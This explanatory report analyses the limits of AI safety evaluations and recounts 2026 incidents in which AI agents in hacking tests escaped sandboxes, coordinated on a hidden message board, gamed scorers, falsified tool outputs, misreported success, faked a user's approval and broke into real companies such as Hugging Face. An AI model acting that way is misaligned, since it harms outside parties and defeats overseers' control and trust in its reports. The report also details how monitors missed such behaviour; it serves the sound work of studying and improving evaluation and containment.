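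Anthropic researchers who worked on the Claude 4 assessment disputed the description. They said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests for the more serious behaviours, and gave less weight to tests that had influenced training. But they had not held back any test until the end, and one of them accepted that improving a model until the best attackers find nothing would recreate much of the problem. They added that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, because Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That reply is weaker for the newest models, which are much more capable.

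### What a clean result can show

Suppose that a developer has avoided these problems and its model never fails in *n* independent runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, which allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero, but the runs cannot establish that.

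For example, Anthropic used a grading model to check Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging. The grader reviewed 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of deliberate underperformance. Even if it missed nothing, the upper limits on the rate of sandbagging are 0.6 per cent for biology and 1 per cent for cybersecurity. This is good evidence against sandbagging widespread enough to distort an average score, but weaker evidence against a model holding back only on the few questions that matter most.

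The full audit is larger, but its 4,100 sessions cover some 2,100 scenarios, or about two sessions each. For any single scenario, two clean sessions leave an upper limit of 78 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut does not work for such small numbers.) Pooling scenarios lowers the limit, provided that they really are similar.

Alignment tests cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment assessment, and the review included the criticism that the list of blind spots omitted some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise such behaviours well, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural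 tests. Scenarios designed to provoke a rare failure can make it common enough to find, but the developer must first guess what will provoke it.

The formula also assumes that the runs resemble real use, and Anthropic lists several ways in which its audit does not. Most sessions are in English, and few are very long. The investigator plays any other AI agents itself, which may not reproduce how agents behave together. The audit has limited coverage of tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, and flaws in the sandbox may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught the recent incidents in which Claude models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low".

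### A mathematical limit on testing from outside

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that for some models, no tester who sees only inputs and outputs (a black-box tester) can reliably estimate the risk in real use. These models respond to a hidden trigger that is rare in tests and common in real use, and without it they behave exactly like a safe model. The trigger can be innocent, such as snow, when engineers test a self-driving car with almost none and then sell it in a snowy region. For a model that recognises tests, the trigger would be any sign that the situation is real.

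Let ε be the chance that a random test contains the trigger, *m* the number of tests, and δ the share of real uses that contain it. *L* is the extra harm when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error in the estimated risk, for either the safe model or the triggered one, will be at least:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in half of real uses, and always makes one of the two models fail completely. After 1,000 tests, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the trigger has never appeared, in which case that model has given the same results as the harmless one. By the formula, the tester's average error is at least 11 percentage points for at least one of them. After 30,000 tests, the chance of never having seen the trigger drops to 5 per cent, in agreement with the 3/n rule.

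The proof concerns the worst case, and Srivastava does not suggest that typical models have such triggers. It also assumes that the two models are indistinguishable whenever the trigger is absent. But today's models often write that they suspect they are being tested, and they sometimes misbehave in tests they have recognised, so testers learn something even when the trigger is missing.

A tester can also choose each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this does not help against triggers scattered at random, but such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. In the example, the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points, which matters only if a single failure could be catastrophic. Srivastava needs a secret key and standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions to construct a trigger that is common in use but that no practical tester can find.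 This construction fits a planted backdoor better than a model that notices clumsy details in its tests.

### How well the remedies work

Developers have four main ways to address these problems: keeping tests separate from training, examining the model's internals, building tests from real use, and continuing to monitor the model after release.

Separate tests have caught real faults. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. The company built a new test from environments that had not caused this problem in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about a fifth of its runs. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use exercises, found that around half rewarded hacking or made it possible,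 and removed those from future training.

Anthropic says that its alignment tests share no prompts, tooling or detailed scenarios with training, except where it notes otherwise. This addresses nostalgebraist's problem only while a test stays separate, and each decision to retrain after a bad result makes the test less useful. Separation also helps little if a model can recognise tests in general. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of particular tests and monitoring systems from the text that models learn from. Cam expects this to be somewhat useful, but the case so far rests on intuition and conceptual argument, and experiments are still under way.

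Examining a model's internals can reveal problems that are not apparent from its behaviour. In one session, Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run anything. The descriptions of its internals at that point referred to the passage as a fabricated summary. Anthropic's investigators also found cases in which the model seemed to have settled on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. They judged that none of this indicated significant misalignment. But they mostly examined an early version of the model, on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so their work does not show that the method would find a problem in a model whose behaviour raised no suspicion.

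Srivastava argues that a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state, avoids the black-box limit because the tester no longer has to wait for a trigger to affect the output. The main obstacle is then the probe's mistakes. Srivastava gives a formula for correcting them, but it works only in special cases. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of inputs contain a trigger and other inputs are harmless, the formula gives only 56 per cent of the true harm from triggered inputs. This error invalidates the paper's sample sizes but not its general argument. The argument also requires samples from real use and a known accuracy for the probe, and developers rarely have a reliable figure for that accuracy.

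Tests built from real use are harder to recognise. Anthropic starts some of its audit sessions from records of its employees' work, but only sparingly, because too many sessions from one source would narrow the audit and a record of one model's work looks unnatural to the next model. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. This may be more useful, since a developer that knows the size of the gap can allow for it, even if it cannot build a test that no model recognises. But the developer can only measure the gap once a model is in use, so for a new model it has to assume that the gap is similar to the previous model's.

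Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests because it examines real work. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written.

Outside Anthropic, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research group. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and a similar share contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's much lower ones, because they count sessions rather than responses and the models and definitions differ. If one response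 in 10,000 were bad, about 2 per cent of 200-response sessions would contain a bad one.

Monitoring may find misconduct only after the harm is done, and a capable model can sometimes evade it. To test for evasion, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do a normal job on a real computer system while secretly carrying out a harmful task, such as copying a password or weakening a firewall. The monitor was another Claude model, given the instructions Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's traffic. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task unnoticed in 13 per cent of attempts when it reasoned at length beforehand and 22 per cent when it did not, the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released.

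Anthropic had searched for the prompts that made the models stealthiest, so these rates do not predict how often a model would sabotage its work unprompted. They do show how much a monitor can miss. When Mythos 5.1 did not reason at length, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts, so the monitor missed roughly two in every five successes.

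## The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, and some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The evaluations described so far could mislead people about a model's dangers, but this one harmed a company that had no part in it. Together, published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers show in unusual detail how OpenAI set up a dangerous test, what warnings its staff received and what they decided.

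### What the test measured

OpenAI was running *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 hacking tasks based on real flaws in widely used programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Each agent, a copy of a model that works on its own with tools, receives one known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. To prove success, it retrieves a "flag", a piece of secret data that it can reach only by running code without permission. Under the published rules, another AI model then reads the record of the attempt and checks that the agent used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. With two hours for each task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

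OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 2026 that it runs such tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, to find out the most a model can do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Critics had found this kind of elicitation lacking in 2025, but the longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join in the misconduct.

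The sandbox therefore had to make up for the missing safeguards. It gave agents no direct internet access, but let them install software packages through a shared internal service. This was safe only if no agent could find and exploit an unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI was in effect relying on an inability argument while it was still testing how good the models were at a similar skill.

### Tasks with no honest solution

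Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Not every flaw in a program lets an attacker take control of it, and test builders can't always tell which ones do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry with the non-profit Redwood Research, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

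OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that at least one model had solved. This fits the explanation that agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly, although hard tasks also kept agents working for longer, which gave them more time to misbehave.

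The same figures cast doubt on earlier scores. If at least 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible, at most 629 have an honest solution. OpenAI's models had produced correct flags for 700, so unless the estimate is too high, they had obtained at least 70 of them some other way. OpenAI's scoring would have counted those as successes, because its version of the test left out the check on how the agent had obtained the flag.

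### Signals and decisions

The main events, according to OpenAI and Hugging Face, were these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents that lacked files for their tasks probed the package service and left notes there for other agents | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| Late May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team noticed some of the notes and the internet access |
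| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out the package service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests with a rebuilt service |
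| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI raised no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |
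| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack |

The advice of 27 June, given two weeks before the break-in began, is the hardest decision to defend. The staff who gave it had already found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI has not explained why the staff gave this advice. They may have thought that strange network activity was normal in a hacking test. If so, relying on staff to notice something odd is a poor safeguard in such a test.

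OpenAI had more reason to resume testing on 7 July, because its staff had fixed the flaw they knew about in the service and the rebuild had erased the agents' messages. But they had not dealt with the behaviour that had compromised the service. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen signs of one in May. Agents found a different flaw and were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in the technical report itself.

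Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff used other AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open model that they could run themselves. The attacking agents, by contrast, were working with many of their safeguards switched off. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it.

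### The scale of the break-in

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, but without its usual cyber filters.

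The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board. But with so many agents, even a very rare success becomes likely. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would succeed is 86 per cent. Once the agents could communicate, one discovery was enough for all of them. At the same odds, a trial with 100 agents would have had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, so starting small would have given little protection without close monitoring.

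Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Most of these continued anyway, though some declined. One group of agents rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner because they considered it unethical, although they were using a hacked system at the time. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them sent an alert.

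OpenAI's first statement described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to ExploitGym. METR came to a different view of their motives. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, agents took less than four hours to work out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, an AI model classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30 per cent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had little time to check these classifications.

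### What the tampering means for the results

The agents' scores from this run don't measure how many tasks they could solve, because the agents could produce flags without hacking the target and OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag. Checking that the agents had hacked the target would help, but they put most of their effort into defeating such a check. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their own work. Some sacrificed their own attempts at a task to gather information about the scoring for the other agents.

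OpenAI concluded from the break-in that the hacking abilities it had seen in tests also apply to real systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold's requirements apply during development, so they cover even a model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI did not place any model at that threshold until Astra.

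Tampering with records has wider consequences because many evaluations depend on people or AI models reading a transcript of what happened. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96, or roughly 7 per cent, contained false outputs that made an agent appear to run one command when something else had happened. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments. The 7 per cent is a minimum, because METR's search missed some cases that it later found by other means, and subtler falsification would be harder to detect. METR found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

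OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This statement and METR's finding may both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because a log can accurately record a tool's output even if the agent has made the tool return something false. In that case, an evaluator needs an independent record of what the computer did, as well as a log that is protected from alteration.

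The agents' reasoning was more trustworthy than their outputs in this case. They wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer but rarely about deceiving people, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to falsify their reasoning. However, the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages are therefore more reliable than their account of motives.

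### Whether OpenAI could run the test safely

The case against OpenAI is that it could not safely run its own safety test. Its staff first saw agents with forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack. They resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. Agents then spent three days breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered the break-in seven days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

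OpenAI points out that the models lacked the protections it uses in its products. In later tests, it found that the rate at which models try to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they have the instructions and software that customers' models have. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt it examined. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they are still a good reason not to assume that a customer's coding assistant would behave like the agents in the test.

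They provide much less evidence about whether OpenAI can test its models safely. The model that harmed Hugging Face was not available to customers, so neither the safeguards on OpenAI's products nor a decision to withhold the model from release could have protected Hugging Face. The public relies on developers to contain a model once it can cause harm, which may be long before anyone decides whether to release it.

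To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had to remove any filter that blocked hacking, because it would have lowered the score. But it could still have watched what the models did, since a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not change the score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but had not extended them to these evaluations.

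OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the test. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this does not show how well it would catch something new. People also have to act on an alert. On 27 June the security tool worked and people investigated, but the test continued.

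OpenAI's openness is a stronger point in its favour, though it took time. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The announcement described the test environment as highly isolated and mentioned neither the warnings in May nor the alert in June. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

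OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. Other developers can learn from the report, which includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice of 27 June. OpenAI also told the maker of the package service about the flaws its agents had exploited, and the maker's release notes credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws (Willison, 2026). But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of its own decisions, because its agreement with METR and Redwood limited them to examining the agents' behaviour.

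The defence is therefore persuasive about OpenAI's products and its willingness to report a failure, but the critics are right about how OpenAI ran the test. The break-in is more direct evidence about whether developers can keep people safe than a gap in a system card, because it harmed an outside company. The harm was limited, however, and far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe.

### The changes OpenAI promised

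OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July and locked away its weights. It also disabled ExploitGym, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. A month later it set out longer-term changes in four areas:

| Area | In force by 26 August, according to OpenAI | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Technical barriers that keep high-risk work off the internet | Wider limits on network access; isolation or replacement of shared services; continuous automated attacks on its own sandboxes |
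| Monitoring | A requirement to monitor the chain of thought in reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of all work in which a model has tools; automatic shutdown if staff do not answer an alert |
| Alignment | Some new training, already part of the next generation of models | Training to stop at broken tasks, distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within permissions during long tasks |
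| Incident response | Alerts at any hour, with the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run; tools to halt evaluations across the company |

Finished and unfinished work are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that high-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines, but in the summary that it was still "implementing more isolated sandboxes". Many items under "changes made" describe tools that OpenAI "is developing". It gave no completion dates. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls by late August, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

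The monitoring requirement closes the most obvious gap, and the unfinished rules on stopping a run address the failure of 27 June. OpenAI has also recognised that the failure of one barrier must not cause another to fail. In July, the package service gave agents both a way to communicate and a way out to the internet, so a single weak point undermined two kinds of isolation.

The plan does less about the test itself. OpenAI intends to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, but does not commit to removing such tasks from its evaluations or adding the missing check on how agents obtain their flags. Training models to stop may also make their abilities harder to measure. A model that gives up on a task because it looks impossible scores the same as one that lacks the skill, and even the people who wrote the hardest hacking tasks may not know which happened.

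## Anthropic's four test incidents and its revised explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents and found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations. On 30 July it blamed the break-ins mainly on a mistake in setting up the tests. On 9 September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, and that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

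### What the models did

Irregular, an outside testing company, built all the challenges involved. Each gave the model a fictional scenario and a hidden flag to retrieve. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

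In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the exercise going. It then entered an outsider's computer, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

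An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model searched for the flag elsewhere, concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

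### The search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and it had found three of the incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

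The review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, and found the January break-in there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

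The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but limited check on it. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

### The explanation of July and that of September

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Its reasoning went roughly like this:

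1. The models said that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation.
2. So they believed it, and reasonably, because their instructions said there was no internet access.
3. A model that attacks a simulated target when asked to is doing its job.

Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 went and said its account might change. But even then, the argument did not fit Opus 4.7 well, because the July report itself recorded that this model had recognised its target as real and carried on.

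By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both the set-up and the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September assessment named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew step 2, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

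### The evidence that changed the explanation

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the system as real at only three points, about 1 per cent of its actions.

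This comparison is less damning than it looks. The copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its instructions has some reason to take a realistic website for a good imitation. But that excuse weakens as evidence builds up. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic detail it meets is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent details, it should be about 91 per cent sure that the internet is real. (Details of this kind are not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation would contain many of them, so its confidence should rise more slowly than that.)

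Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen close to zero.

Anthropic then altered the clues in the transcripts and reran the model from that point. This tests whether a stated belief caused the behaviour, because a model that attacks only targets it thinks are fake should attack less when the target looks real.

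| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the system was real | It said the target might be real in 88 per cent of runs instead of 11, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45 per cent) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of runs |
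| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | It acted against the target in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 69 before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23 per cent, almost all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 per cent |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It backed off in none of the runs, compared with 5.5 per cent before |
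| Research model | Put a statement that the company was real into its reasoning | It backed off in every run |

The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Added signs that the target was real changed what the model said about it, but the model stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. It seems to have needed that proof before it would stop, whereas a careful human tester would not have gone on without proof that the target was fake.

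The model was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27 per cent of the time instead of 13) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or cut back only 7 per cent of the time. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity picked up possible signs of unspoken doubts, but the company regards those results as inconclusive on their own.

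Opus 4.7 usually said that it was authorised to enter the company's systems, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. Since a simple notice made such a difference, clearer instructions might have prevented most of the damage in that incident.

The research model's result undermines the most reassuring part of the July report. Anthropic had said that its most recent model stopped once it realised the target was real, and that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not,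 the model might have continued indefinitely.

Some of the experiments support the July view that the tests were partly to blame. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to report a broken task and quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A reminder to stay within the stated targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns since reading it. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end.

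These experiments have limits. The replays started partway through a transcript, so any harmful behaviour earlier in it may have made the model more likely to continue that behaviour. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, and AI graders classified most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, and bases its revised explanation mainly on them.

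### How the newer models behaved

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran its models through them from the beginning. In one scenario, a hacking exercise could not be solved within its permitted scope, and the model could reach what looked like the real internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary computing tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

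| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Their improvement on ordinary tasks is clearer.

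Anthropic doubts how far the percentages apply outside the simulation. The AI model that ran the exercise was trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the tested model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. For instance, the messages from supposed humans came from an AI model and may have sounded like it.

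The last doubt is the most serious, because in the real incidents Mythos 5 and the research model did harm after deciding that real systems were fake. Suppose a model decides that a simulation is fake in 60 per cent of runs and behaves badly in half of those, giving it a score of 30 per cent. Its rate of bad behaviour in a real setting depends on how often it wrongly decides that the setting is fake. That could be 1 per cent of the time or 50, and the simulation cannot measure it. The scores do give some evidence of what the models will do once they decide that a setting is fake, and Anthropic is right to find this worrying in models that cannot reliably tell real settings from simulated ones.

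### Why the earlier audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe, though they had found milder versions. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has now made such exercises a standard part of its audits and is adding tests that run for thousands of turns. It expects that other gaps remain.

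The alignment tests had given one faint warning before release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had early exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. It did not outweigh employees' preference for that version, which they found much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

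Monitoring would not have made up for this. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through the system that reviews its staff's use of Claude after the fact. The monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch bad intentions that the model writes down, but it can also mislead the monitor when the model has convinced itself of something false. The filters on Anthropic's products would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth, but the tests ran without them.

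Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches tests live, blocks attempts to leave the sandbox and ends the run. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, though the company designed it with them in mind. Outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual filters must now check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and confirm that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The check for a solution targets a cause that OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face break-in mostly did not address.

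### Similar incidents at UK AISI, Meta and Google

On 28 July, a day after Anthropic notified the organisations its models had entered, UK AISI discovered an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

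This incident matters for judging Anthropic's two explanations because UK AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so a false statement that there was no internet cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. Some of the prompts were faulty and made the task look impossible within its limits, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. UK AISI could not yet tell when the model understood that its actions were real.

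The British case also makes Anthropic's assessment less reassuring. The assessment found no attempt in its four incidents to conceal evidence or work with other agents. In the British test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic did not cover this incident in its September assessment but plans to assess it separately.

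Models from Meta and Google also hacked companies during Irregular's tests. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company after Irregular gave it internet access by mistake, as Willison noted. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during another Irregular test, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

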